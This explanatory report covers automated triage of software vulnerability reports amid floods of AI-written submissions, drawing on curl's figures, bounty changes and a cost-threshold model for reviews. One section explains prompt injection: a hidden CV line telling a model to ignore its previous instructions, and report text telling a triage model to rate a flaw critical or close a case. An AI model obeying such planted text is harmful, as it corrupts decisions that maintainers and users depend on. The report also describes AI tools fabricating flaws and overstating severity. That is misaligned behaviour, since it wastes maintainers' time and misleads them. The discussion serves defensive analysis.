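# Automated triage of security and safety reports under flooding and manipulation

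## What triage of incoming reports involves

In software security, triage means deciding whether each incoming report is real, how serious it is, and who should act on it. The reports concern vulnerabilities, which are bugs that let someone do something the software's security should prevent, such as run commands on a stranger's computer over the network. Most bugs, such as a misplaced button, don't help an attacker and so are not vulnerabilities. Reporters, who may be people or AI agents, submit reports to companies with paid security staff or, for open-source software (whose code anyone may read and reuse), to maintainers, the people responsible for a project, who are often unpaid volunteers. AI developers receive similar reports about their models.

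Some organisations run a bug bounty, a programme that pays for valid vulnerability reports. Many now also use a triage model, a language model that reads reports and proposes or makes triage decisions, sometimes with tools that let it run code or close a ticket. Triage models are attractive because AI tools have made reports very easy to write, while judging each one takes a skilled person's time.

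### The path of one report

curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, runs in billions of phones, cars and servers, and a small group of maintainers looks after its security. The project's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described the path a report took in September of that year.

The reporter files the report on HackerOne, a commercial platform for such programmes, where only the reporter and curl's security team can see it. Someone on the team replies within an hour on average. The team, at that time seven experienced maintainers, then assesses the claim, which takes from hours to several days and usually occupies several of them. The team closes most reports because they identify no security problem, or moves them to the public bug tracker because they describe ordinary bugs. If a report might have merit, the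 team questions the reporter and runs the reproducer, the code or steps that trigger the reported flaw.

A small fraction of reports get through this. For each one, the team and the reporter work out what triggers the flaw and what an attacker could do with it, and rate its severity as low, medium, high or critical. They also write a first patch, partly to check that they have understood the problem. In 2025 the team put patches for low and medium flaws straight into the public code with no mention of security. It held back patches for high and critical flaws until about 48 hours before the next release.

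To publish a flaw, the team writes an advisory that explains the mistake and lists the affected versions, and it assigns a CVE identifier, the flaw's number in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the release, it warns the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day, it publishes the advisory, the fix and the original report. Releases came every eight weeks.

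curl has since changed parts of this route. It stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, and since 26 October 2026 it has handled low and medium flaws in public.

A false report can get through several of the same steps. Stenberg's *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a January 2024 post, describes one that arrived on the morning of 28 December 2023. It alleged a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol for two-way connections. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix, and the reporter had a decent record on HackerOne. Stenberg sent a standard reply, and nineteen minutes later he had read the code three times without finding the flaw. He asked where exactly the overflow happened, received fluent but wrong answers over several rounds, and closed the report that afternoon.

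### Outcomes and errors

A report can end in one of five ways.

| Outcome | Meaning | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The bug breaks a security promise | Rate it, fix it, publish an advisory |
| Ordinary bug | The fault is real but breaks no security promise | Fix it like any other bug |
| Duplicate | Someone else has already reported the flaw | Point to the earlier report |
| Out of scope | The project's policy excludes this kind of problem | Close it and cite the policy |
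| False claim | The flaw does not exist as described | Close it and explain why |

A junk report is one whose central claim is false or made up. Maintainers call it "AI slop" when a model wrote it. The reporter may still be sincere, since beginners can send junk reports by mistake.

Platforms define these categories differently, so their closing statistics are not directly comparable. HackerOne's *Report States* uses "informative" for reports that contain valid information but require no action, including many out-of-scope reports. Intigriti, a rival platform, lists "out of scope" as a separate closing reason in its *Submission states & close reasons*. Stenberg used HackerOne's "informative" label for ordinary bugs. False claims on HackerOne fall under "not applicable" or "spam". A resolved vulnerability adds seven points to the reporter's HackerOne reputation score, while "not applicable"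 subtracts five and "spam" subtracts ten.

A written policy determines which reports are in scope. curl, for example, closes without action any report of a low or medium flaw that affects only releases more than three years old. Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability takes more judgement. Late in 2025 a reporter showed that curl could accept the wrong security certificate for a hostname that begins with a dot. Such hostnames are illegal in the internet's naming system, and an attack would also require several other unlikely conditions. The team agreed that the bug existed and fixed it, but disagreed with the reporter about whether it could hurt anyone and refused it a CVE identifier. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which administers the CVE catalogue. According to Stenberg, MITRE sided with curl in June 2026.

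Triage can make two kinds of error. It can close or leave unread a report of a real flaw (a missed report, or false negative), or it can pass on as real a report that describes no vulnerability (a false alarm, or false positive). A stricter filter generally produces fewer false alarms but more missed reports.

A false alarm is much easier to notice than a missed report. A developer who tries to fix the reported flaw will find that it doesn't exist, but a missed report goes unnoticed until someone else reports the flaw or an attacker uses it. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of triage. Of the 415 reports curl had received by January 2024, 64 described real vulnerabilities, so a rule that closed every report unread would have been right about 85 percent of the time while missing all 64. Missed reports remain a problem with automation. In a February talk, *Open Source Security in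 spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) listed AI tools "dismissing valid reports" among the effects of AI on open source.

### Why strangers write and few people read

A project that accepted reports only from people it knows would avoid much of this work, but it would miss flaws that only outsiders find. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, a standard handbook from CERT/CC, says that software makers "have no monopoly" on discovering vulnerabilities in their products. Attackers study the same code without needing permission. According to Stenberg, most reports to curl come from people who have never submitted anything to the project before, and many use pseudonyms.

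In *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other American, Japanese, Dutch and British agencies also advise suppliers to open reporting to the public, set no conditions of nationality or age, and consider accepting anonymous reports. They note that the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the EU to maintain a disclosure policy.

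Vulnerability reports need to be kept secret because a report of a real flaw also shows attackers how to target anyone who runs the software and hasn't yet installed a fix. The Open Source Security Foundation warns in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that if a project tests a patch in public, an observant attacker may work out the flaw and exploit it before the release. It recommends that a small, trusted team handle such reports on a need-to-know basis.

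On 15 September 2026, for example, the curl team received a report of a serious bug that could let a malicious server run its own code on a machine uploading data to it. The team confirmed the bug within hours, kept it private and brought the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg announced the new date, 14 October.

Secrecy limits how many people can help fix a flaw. OpenSSF concedes that a fix developed in private gets little outside feedback and may not solve the problem. CISA and its partners add that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may discover the flaw independently. curl handles low- and medium-severity flaws in the open. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit them, because it also lets more people help assess and fix them. Serious flaws still create a bottleneck, because anyone can report one but only a few people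 may read the reports.

### How a language model reads a report

A triage model seems like a natural way to ease the bottleneck, because it can read private reports at any hour without tiring. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer by predicting one token at a time. To use one for triage, an operator writes instructions telling it to decide whether a report describes a vulnerability, suggest a severity, and reply in a certain format. Software then adds the stranger's report, perhaps with extracts from the code, and sends everything to the model together.

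A model receives its input as a single continuous stream of tokens, as Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. Markers divide the stream into roles. One role holds the operator's instructions, another the user's messages, and a third the material that comes from outside through a tool, such as a web page. The operator's instructions take priority over the user's messages, and the model should use outside material as information but never as instructions. Developers train models to respect this order, but the markers are also tokens in the stream, and no separate mechanism prevents a model from acting on a sentence in the wrong role.

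This makes prompt injection possible, where someone places text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate's CV contains a hidden line telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. A vulnerability report can contain a similar line telling the triage model to rate the flaw critical or close the case.

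His title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that sort, and that designers should plan for a model that an outsider can sometimes steer. Injected instructions are hard to recognize in vulnerability reports, because honest reports are also full of commands and attack code. A report about a flaw in an AI product may even have to quote the hostile text that triggers it.

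### What the senders want

Three pressures on triage differ in what the sender hopes to gain.

The most familiar bad reports are junk, sent in the hope that a person will read and believe them and give the sender a reward or credit. Stenberg calls these senders "luck seekers". They search the code for suspicious patterns or run a basic scanner, then forward the results without analysis in case one of them pays. OpenSSF lists a CVE identifier and public acknowledgement among reporters' usual requests, so even a project that pays nothing has something to offer luck seekers.

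Someone who writes a prompt injection is addressing the triage model and may prefer that no person reads the text. They might want to get a false report accepted, get a true one closed, or misuse the tools the model controls, and a single successful report is enough to do this.

Burying a real report means submitting many reports, or misleading ones, to keep it from being noticed or acted on. This would most obviously benefit someone who already exploits the reported flaw and wants it to stay open. PC Perspective's *LLM Hallucinated Security Reports A Nightmare For Open Source Projects* (2024) was early to raise the possibility that people could use false reports to deliberately interfere with a project, but it gave no example.

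A remedy for one of these pressures may do nothing for another. Ending a bounty discourages people who submit reports hoping to get lucky, but it doesn't deter someone who profits from a flaw staying unfixed. Requiring a reproducer stops many invented claims, but someone trying to bury a report could still send a stream of genuine but trivial bugs, each with a working reproducer. Triagers can seldom tell a sender's aim from a single report, and enough junk can hide a real report even if nobody intended it to.

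### The first complaints

Complaints about machine-written reports began soon after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023 Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, banned fifteen users for submitting reports written with ChatGPT (CoinDesk, *Crypto White Hat Platform Immunefi Banned 15 ChatGPT-Generated Bug Reports. Here's Why*, 2023). The reports were well written and properly formatted but referred to functions that did not exist in the projects' code (Immunefi, *ChatGPT Security Report*, 2023).

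The first widely read complaint in open source was Stenberg's post of 2 January 2024, which included the WebSocket case. He wrote that rubbish reports had never troubled curl much before because the team could spot them quickly. Now the reports were more polished, and "the better the crap, the longer time and the more energy" the team spent before closing one.

Seth Larson made a similar complaint that December in *Slop security reports for open source* (2024). He was the security developer-in-residence at the Python Software Foundation and helped triage reports for several projects (IT Brew, *Devs warn AI-generated, inaccurate bug reports are slamming open-source projects*, 2025). He said secrecy made the problem harder to see because it discouraged maintainers from comparing experiences or asking for help. He advised them to treat low-quality reports as if they were malicious and spend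 almost no effort answering them (quoted in ITPro, *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad*). This saves time but could cause maintainers to miss valid reports. Stenberg had already pointed out that honest reporters with weak English also use AI to phrase what they found.

These complaints date from a period when a machine-written report was almost certainly wrong. The Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, whom Simon Willison (2026) quoted on 3 April, said that the slop had been "kind of funny" and had not really worried his colleagues. Then, about a month before he spoke, "the world switched", he said, and open-source projects began to receive AI-made reports that were good and real. Stenberg reported the same change at curl that spring. Good reports need more work than junk, since each one ends in a fix and often an advisory. By Stenberg's account, curl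 was also receiving security reports of all kinds in 2026 at four to five times the 2024 rate.

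## Measuring the flood and the capacity it needs

To plan its triage, a team needs to know how many reports arrive, what share turn out to describe real vulnerabilities (the confirmed rate), what shares are ordinary bugs and duplicates, and how many hours of skilled work each report takes. The number of reports alone doesn't show the workload, because maintainers can close obvious junk quickly, while a correct report about an obscure bug may take a day and still lead to no advisory.

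curl tracks most of these. Stenberg's October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, include graphs of the time between reports, the rate of AI slop, the confirmed rate, and the share of reports that were bugs but not vulnerabilities. He also lists duplicates as a problem, though he puts no number on them.

All these figures depend on what the team counts as one report. On 5 November 2026, curl received a single automated email containing 45 findings from OSS-Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects for flaws. Stenberg filed each finding as a separate issue, so one email became 45 reports (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*).

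If a team calculates its confirmed rate while it is still assessing some of the reports, the rate will be too low. It is safer to take all the reports from one period and calculate the rate once the team has decided on each.

### curl's reports in 2025 and 2026

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). About 20 percent were AI slop, and by early July about 5 percent had turned out to be real vulnerabilities. The slop figure is probably too low, because it counts only the reports the team could recognize as machine-written. Stenberg suspected AI in many of the other bad reports but couldn't prove it.

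Stenberg wrote that by September 2025 the pace was three or four a week. In his talk the following February, he estimated that one report in 20 or 30 was real, down from what was once one in six.

The reports then improved. curl stopped paying rewards, left HackerOne, and came back to it in March 2026 after finding GitHub's reporting system inadequate. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem from that month. The share of reports that were confirmed rose to 15 or 16 percent, about the same as in 2024 or slightly higher, while reports arrived at roughly double the 2025 rate. By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*).

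Those averages hide large bursts. On 14 May, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it typically got in two months of 2024 (Stenberg's weekly email, *Daniel's week*, of 18 May 2026). In mid-October, about ten a day arrived over a weekend and the days after it (*Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026). Stenberg had set aside that Saturday to catch up on old reports, but spent most of the week on new ones. A team that can handle only the average cannot absorb a burst, and as Stenberg said in May, nobody knows when the next one will come.

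In late October, curl moved its low and medium severity flaws into its public issue tracker. Every claimed vulnerability there first gets the label "ASSESS", which the maintainers replace with "NONE" or a severity level once they have decided (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). Anyone can now count the outcomes, except for serious flaws, which still go through HackerOne. These are a small part of the total. In recent years the team could quickly place over 90 percent of submissions below high severity (Stenberg, 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Still, the split has made it harder for curl itself to keep a total. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026 describes the volume only as "quite a large amount" and mentions that 25 more OSS-Scanner findings had arrived, which the team put off until after its next release.

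### Counts from companies, platforms and surveys

Microsoft's queue is far larger. In *Needle problem?*, Casey Ellis (2026), who helped build the bounty platform Bugcrowd, reports figures from a conference talk by Joe Miller about running Microsoft's queue. Submissions had grown tenfold, to around 10,000 a month. The share in which Microsoft found "nothing to fix" peaked at 42 percent and had since fallen to 24 percent.

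Subtracting Microsoft's 24 percent from 100 gives 76 percent, which isn't comparable to curl's 15 percent because a report that leads to a fix may describe an ordinary bug, which curl doesn't count as confirmed. The nearest equivalent for curl is a little under 60 percent, the sum of its vulnerabilities and its ordinary bugs, which were about 43 percent of reports for most of 2026. Even that comparison is rough, since Ellis doesn't explain where Microsoft puts duplicates.

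Microsoft paid rewards of over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports in the year to June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026). At 10,000 reports a month, its queue receives that many in about eight days. The monthly figure covers a different period and counts every report sent, whether or not it qualified for a reward, so measuring Microsoft's triage load by rewarded reports would greatly underestimate it.

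HackerOne reported that submissions across its platform rose 76 percent in a year, to a record in March 2026, and that about 25 percent of findings were confirmed as exploitable. Both figures come from a press release launching a product for validating findings (TechIntelPro's *HackerOne Introduces h1 Validation to Help Enterprises Manage Surge in AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities* (2026)), so the company had a reason to stress the growth. The figures also pool many organisations' programmes, each with its own scope rules. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) reports that HackerOne's third quarter was another record, 22 percent above the second.

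Other, less detailed counts also show increases. Dustin Childs of the security company TrendAI wrote that the rate of submissions to its programme had "essentially tripled" (CRN's *Microsoft Discloses 'Monstrous' Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*). An audience member at Stenberg's February talk described a 600 percent increase at a project that had never offered a bounty. Nearly everyone who counts finds growth, but the multiples start from different dates, so they can't be averaged into one rate for the whole field.

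*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a Linux Foundation survey about proposed code changes rather than vulnerability reports. The 234 respondents, all open-source contributors or maintainers, estimated that about a quarter of the code changes submitted to their projects were low-quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. These figures are impressions, and they combine low-quality work with AI-generated work, which curl's reports since March show to be different things. The survey is still relevant to capacity because maintainers often have to review both code changes and vulnerability reports. Maintainers of the large projects now rank burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

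The share of reports confirmed varies widely, even when large companies with capable models send them. Microsoft researchers sent 59 AI-aided bug reports to the Linux kernel project, and by November 2026 these had produced 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE identifiers, a CVE for 56 percent of the reports (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). curl confirmed five of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner, or 11 percent. These rates are a poor way to compare the two companies' tools, because the kernel and curl are different programs whose maintainers may set different bars for a CVE. The curl team had also just raised its bar, and now classes as ordinary bugs many far-fetched cases that it would once have rated as low-severity vulnerabilities.

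### From false reports to mostly accurate ones

Around the time curl's reports improved, the project stopped paying for them and AI tools got better. Ending the bounty may have driven away some people who sent reports hoping for a lucky reward. But on 4 February, a few days after the payments stopped, Stenberg posted that early data suggested it might not make much difference. When he later asked other projects on Mastodon, people from 27 of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him that they also saw more and better reports. He calls the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed a change were more likely to answer. Still, ending curl's bounty can hardly have improved the reports sent to Firefox, so better tools are the more likely explanation.

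For example, writing a reproducer used to be a difficult part of a reporter's work, but now it takes "a prompt or two", according to Stenberg (2026) in *ignore the slop*. In the months before October, curl received hundreds of reports, and he believes that every one involved AI to some extent. Machine-written prose no longer helps a triager tell good reports from bad.

The word "accurate" needs qualifying, because about 15 percent of reports described vulnerabilities and 43 percent described ordinary bugs, which leaves around two in five that described neither. Few of those were invented. Some were probably duplicates, and Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 mentions several that resulted from unclear documentation. The most common weakness was in judging security, as reporters and their tools often understood what the code did but misjudged whether an attacker could use it.

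The OSS-Scanner batch shows this. Anthropic's email presented all 45 findings as vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 low. curl's maintainers accepted the medium one as low and agreed with four others. They judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three to be no fault. The last finding was wrong, and its proposed patch would have introduced the vulnerability it was meant to fix. So 41 of the 45 identified something that needed fixing, but only five were vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the findings were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

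Better reports have increased the work because each valid one also needs a patch and often an advisory. According to Stenberg's slides, each issue takes hours to days, and higher-quality reports take longer, although the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the flaw. Ordinary bugs also add to the work. Thirteen days after the OSS-Scanner email, eleven of the bugs it listed were still unfixed, and Stenberg observed that AI tools tend to find problems no user has run into.

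Several smaller problems add to this. Reports now run to hundreds of lines and often contain repetition. People running the same tools on the same code send detailed duplicates, and someone has to read them closely to recognize that they match. Few reporters contribute a fix.

Finding possible flaws has become very cheap. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of an application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which would cost about $128,000, or about 400 times as much as the scan. The half hour is an assumption, and Contrast has an interest in making plain scanning look wasteful. But even at three minutes per finding, the review would cost about 40 times as much as the scan.

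Figures from curl allow a rough estimate of when a small team runs out of time. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each. That is 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. Stenberg worked about 50 hours a week on curl, and he thought the other six members of the security team might have three hours a week each. The team would therefore have 68 hours a week if everyone did nothing but triage.

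| Period | Reports a week | Person-hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 2 | 3 to 24 |
| May 2026 | 7 | 11 to 84 |
| Burst of October 2026, if it had lasted a week | 70 | 105 to 840 |

In 2025 the team could handle the reports, but this left less time for other work. In May 2026 the upper estimate of the work exceeded the team's total capacity, and at October's pace even the lowest estimate exceeded it. The estimates use hours per report from the era of junk reports, so they probably understate the work in 2026.

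The number of real flaws grew faster than the number of reports. Two reports a week at a confirmed rate of 5 percent yield about one vulnerability every ten weeks, while seven a week at 15 percent yield about one every week. Curl's published figures are consistent with this. In late May, Stenberg expected the project to pass 30 CVEs for the year before the end of June, and in October it had 22 vulnerabilities waiting for a single release (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

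### The case against ignoring AI-written reports

Many people who object to AI on ethical grounds have told Stenberg to "just ignore" the slop, meaning any report made with AI. He answers that real vulnerabilities put users at risk no matter who or what found them. Curl's open-source licence gives no guarantees, so it doesn't oblige the project to fix flaws. But the project has a reputation for security to protect, and some of its developers, including Stenberg, sell support contracts that include secure releases.

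His argument is stronger because attackers can use the same AI tools to find the same flaws and not report them. AI was also involved in every recent report, so a rule against AI-made reports would close all of them.

If curl had ignored AI-made reports, it would have missed the September 2026 bug, the first flaw it had rated high since October 2023. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 14 November 2026 mentions that Anthropic found and reported the bug.

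The usual reply is that such finds are rare and the rest of the flood wears people out. Stenberg would agree with much of that, since he wrote after the first OSS-Scanner batch that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. By his argument, a team shouldn't close a report because of how someone made it, but it may still spend less time on less important reports.

### Queues built never to miss

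According to Ellis, the triage queues at Bugcrowd and many other places followed the principle that a real vulnerability should never become a false negative. He still thinks the principle is right, because a missed report does much more harm than a false alarm, which wastes about an hour. When a report is missed, a good researcher may conclude that the queue isn't worth the effort, and the flaw stays open for the next person who finds it, who may not report it.

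In practice the principle meant that every plausible report got the benefit of the doubt and a skilled person's time to disprove it. That was workable while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Now anyone can produce them in bulk, and they take longer to reject than obviously wrong ones. Ellis doesn't blame the triagers, who he thinks are working within a model designed for different conditions.

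Microsoft has more empty reports to disprove even though their share of submissions has fallen from its peak of 42 percent to 24 percent. If the share had been 42 percent when Microsoft received 1,000 submissions a month, it would have had 420 empty reports to disprove. At 24 percent of 10,000, it has 2,400. Miller said each takes an engineer at least an hour, which adds up to at least 2,400 hours a month. A full-time engineer works about 160 hours a month, so Microsoft needs the equivalent of at least 15 engineers just to establish that these reports contain nothing to fix. That estimate doesn't include work on the other 7,600 reports.

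### When a report deserves a person's time

A never-miss queue in effect treats the loss from a missed report as unlimited, so any chance of a real flaw justifies a review. A team with limited hours needs a threshold, which it can derive from the chance *p* that a report is real, the loss *L* if the team closes a real one unread, and the cost *c* of a review.

If the team closes the report unread, it loses *L* with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it reviews the report, it pays *c* whether or not the flaw exists, and assuming the reviewer recognizes a real flaw, it avoids the loss. A review is therefore worthwhile when

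*p* × *L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*.

If reviewers recognize only a fraction *r* of real flaws, the left side becomes *r* × *p* × *L*, since a review that misses the flaw prevents nothing.

curl's old rewards give a feel for the numbers. It used to pay $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Contrast's example implies a labour cost of about $72 an hour. If the rewards stood for the loss, an hour's review of a supposed low-severity flaw would pay for itself when the chance that it was real exceeded 14 percent. For a critical flaw the threshold would be 0.7 percent. If a review takes four person-hours, which is well within the range Stenberg gave, the thresholds rise to 58 percent and 3 percent. With a confirmed rate of about 15 percent, a typical low-severity claim would then not be worth the time, while almost any credible claim of a critical flaw would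 be.

The rewards are a poor measure of loss. A critical flaw in software on billions of devices could cost its users far more than $10,000, which pushes the threshold for such claims close to zero. For minor flaws the true loss may be below $500, particularly if somebody else is about to report the same thing. Stenberg thought other people would probably have found and reported the OSS-Scanner findings if Anthropic hadn't. A report that turns out to describe an ordinary bug also still improves the software, a benefit of review that the rule leaves out.

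The team has to make its own estimate of *L*. In the bounty years, reporters labeled nearly every report to curl "critical" because critical flaws paid the most, so their ratings were almost useless for estimating it.

When a team has more worthwhile reviews than hours to do them, wages don't capture the full cost of a review, because it also takes time from other reports. The team should start with the reports where *p* × *L* is largest per hour of work and go down the list until its time runs out. Some reports that pass the simple test will go unread, and the team must either accept those losses or find a faster way to review.

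### What an automatic filter passes and loses

A triage model can do the first check with less effort than a human reviewer. Suppose a filter passes 95 percent of real reports to a person and rejects 90 percent of false ones. The mix of real and false reports that reaches reviewers still depends on the base rate, the share of incoming reports that are real. The table gives the results for 10,000 reports at three base rates. The lowest is about curl's rate in early 2025, the middle one is close to its rate after March 2026, and the highest is HackerOne's figure.

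| Share of reports that are real | Real reports passed | False reports passed | Share of passed reports that are real | Real reports lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 33% | 25 |
| 15% | 1,425 | 850 | 63% | 75 |
| 25% | 2,375 | 750 | 76% | 125 |

At a base rate of 25 percent, 10,000 reports include 2,500 real ones and 7,500 false ones. The filter passes 95 percent of the real reports and 10 percent of the false ones, so 3,125 reports reach a person, and 76 percent of those are real. At a base rate of 5 percent, there are 500 real reports and 9,500 false ones. With the same error rates, the filter passes 475 real reports and 950 false ones, so two-thirds of what reaches a person is false.

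A real report is 9.5 times as likely to pass the filter as a false one (95 percent against 10 percent), so passing the filter multiplies the odds that a report is real by 9.5, whatever they were before. Odds of 1 to 3 become 9.5 to 3, a 76 percent probability, and odds of 1 to 19 become 9.5 to 19, or 33 percent.

The losses move in the opposite direction. The filter always closes 5 percent of the real reports, so when a shift from junk to accurate reports raises the base rate from 5 to 25 percent, it closes five times as many of them. Nobody sees these losses. The people who read what the filter passes see fewer false alarms and will probably conclude that it has improved, although it hasn't changed.

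The review rule also applies to the reports the filter closes. At a base rate of 25 percent, the filter closes 6,875 reports, of which 125, or one in 55, are real. Having a person reread them all would be worthwhile only if a missed flaw cost more than 55 times as much as a review. At a base rate of 5 percent, one closed report in 343 is real, so a missed flaw would have to cost more than 343 times as much. Rereading every closed report is hard to justify for minor flaws but may well be worthwhile for serious ones. A team that can't reread them all can at least check a random sample.

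The example optimistically assumes that the filter's two error rates stay fixed. Rejecting 90 percent of false reports was presumably easier when many of them cited functions that didn't exist. If false reports become more plausible and the filter rejects only 70 percent of them, then at a base rate of 25 percent it passes 4,625 reports, of which 51 percent are real. At an hour per report, reviewers would spend 1,500 more hours to find the same 2,375 real reports. A filter tested on false reports from 2025 may therefore need far more reviewers in 2026 than its test results suggest.

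## Setting rules for who may report and with what proof

A project can also reduce its load before any filter runs by restricting who may report or what a report must contain. When a listener at his February talk asked how a project with no bounty could slow its reports, Stenberg answered that there were many ways, but all of them made reporting harder for everybody. A project should therefore judge each rule by whether it slows someone who sends hundreds of reports more than it slows an honest person who has found one real flaw.

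### Declarations, bans and ridicule

curl tried some of the mildest rules first. Stenberg added a question to the submission form that required reporters to declare whether they had used AI. It worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. The rule depended on the honesty of the people it was supposed to catch, while an honest reporter who ticked the box invited suspicion. It would tell curl even less today, since AI has a part in every report.

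He also banned reporters who used AI, but a banned person could open a new account the next day. Bans work better when accounts are hard to replace. Stenberg's *curl security moves again* (2026) lists what curl wants from a reporting system, including limits on how fast one person can submit and on how new an account may be. A minimum account age would make someone who stumbles on a flaw today wait to report it, while a patient mass sender can register accounts in advance.

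Public shaming had some effect but did not stop the junk reports. curl's notice to reporters, quoted in the blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, threatened to "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting the team's time. That threat poses little risk to someone using a throwaway pseudonym, but more to a student who misreads the documentation and reports under her own name.

### curl stops paying

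curl had run its bounty since April 2019, and in July 2025 Stenberg wrote that he had previously considered it a success. In a message to curl's mailing list, he then suggested that the rewards might have served their purpose, and that without them the project would have no reason to stay on HackerOne.

Curl stopped paying bug bounties on 31 January 2026. Stenberg said in etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties* that the project had to slow the flood of reports "in order not to drown". Joshua Rogers, a bug hunter known for using AI, thought ending the rewards was a great idea. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the prospect of money had tempted people to invent flaws, which overloaded the team. Stenberg expected the best reporters to keep sending reports without the money.

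At the same time, curl moved its private reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which many open-source projects already used. The move lasted less than a month, and Stenberg called it a mistake. GitHub emailed out the full text of every secret report, and the team could not turn this off. Maintainers also could not block an author from the report itself, publish an invalid report marked as invalid, or label reports as slop to count them later. Stenberg thought returning to plain email would be worse, because the team would lose track of open cases and could use a sender's past conduct only to ban them. On 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

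### How much the money mattered

The fall in reports to curl in February 2026 is hard to interpret because the project changed platform and stopped paying for reports at the same time. On 12 February, Stenberg wrote in *Daniel's week* that fewer reports were arriving, but that slop had already reached the new inbox. On 27 February he wrote that the project had received eight reports during its month on GitHub. New ones came in as soon as HackerOne reopened, as if their senders had been waiting for it. Those senders knew, or could easily have known, that curl no longer paid, so at least part of the fall came from the change of platform.

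One of the eight reports described a real vulnerability. Eight reports are too few to show an improvement on the one in 20 or 30 that Stenberg had estimated earlier that month. Even if only one report in 25 were real, a batch of eight would contain at least one real report 28 percent of the time.

The timing also counts against the end of payments as the main cause of the better reports. Stenberg dates the change in quality to March, a month after the money stopped. Microsoft kept paying throughout, and its share of empty reports still fell. The end of curl's bounty doesn't explain Microsoft's improvement or the growth in accurate reports at curl, but better models explain both.

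Money may still attract the worst reports. Google was still paying bounties for reports on its open-source software in September 2026, long after the models improved, and it described the vast majority of automated submissions as invalid. But Google may have counted any report that didn't qualify for a reward as invalid. By that standard, most of curl's unpaid reports are invalid too, since only about 15 percent describe vulnerabilities. Ending payment probably drove off some of the people who invented flaws but did little to deter everyone else.

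An honest reporter loses the reward. A hobbyist may not mind, but a professional who spends weeks finding a flaw has a reason to look at other software instead, or to sell the flaw to someone who will pay.

### Demanding a reproducer or a patch

Requiring proof moves some of the checking from the project to the sender. In May 2026, GitHub began requiring reports to its own bug bounty program to include a working proof of concept that shows what an attacker could gain, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. GitHub also publishes a list of problems it doesn't reward. It now closes reports of these problems as "not applicable", which can lower the sender's HackerOne reputation.

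Google changed its Chrome and Android bounties in the same direction that spring. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports Google's observation that AI had made long write-ups effortless and that its own tools could now explain a bug and suggest a fix. Google therefore preferred short reports containing only a reproducer and the files needed to check it. For Chrome, it set the base reward for memory-safety bugs at $500, with more for bugs that an attacker can reach and exploit. It dropped some bonuses because of the volume of AI-generated reports. For the hardest attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones, which anyone can describe plausibly but very few people can make work, it raised the top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million.

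A sender can fake an ordinary proof. In May 2025 curl received a report claiming an exploit in its code for HTTP/3, a web protocol, with a proof of concept, set-up instructions and debugger output. The function it named did not exist in curl, and the sender or a model had made up the debugger session. Stenberg said he wasted far too much time on it. Running the code would expose most fakes of this kind, but a person or an automated system would have to run it.

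Senders can also satisfy the proof rule honestly with findings that hardly matter. Stenberg describes a November email from Anthropic to curl with 45 findings. Each came with its own report and reproducer, and many had a suggested patch, but only five were vulnerabilities. A proof rule works well against invented flaws, curl's problem in 2025, but much less well against real bugs with exaggerated consequences, its problem in 2026.

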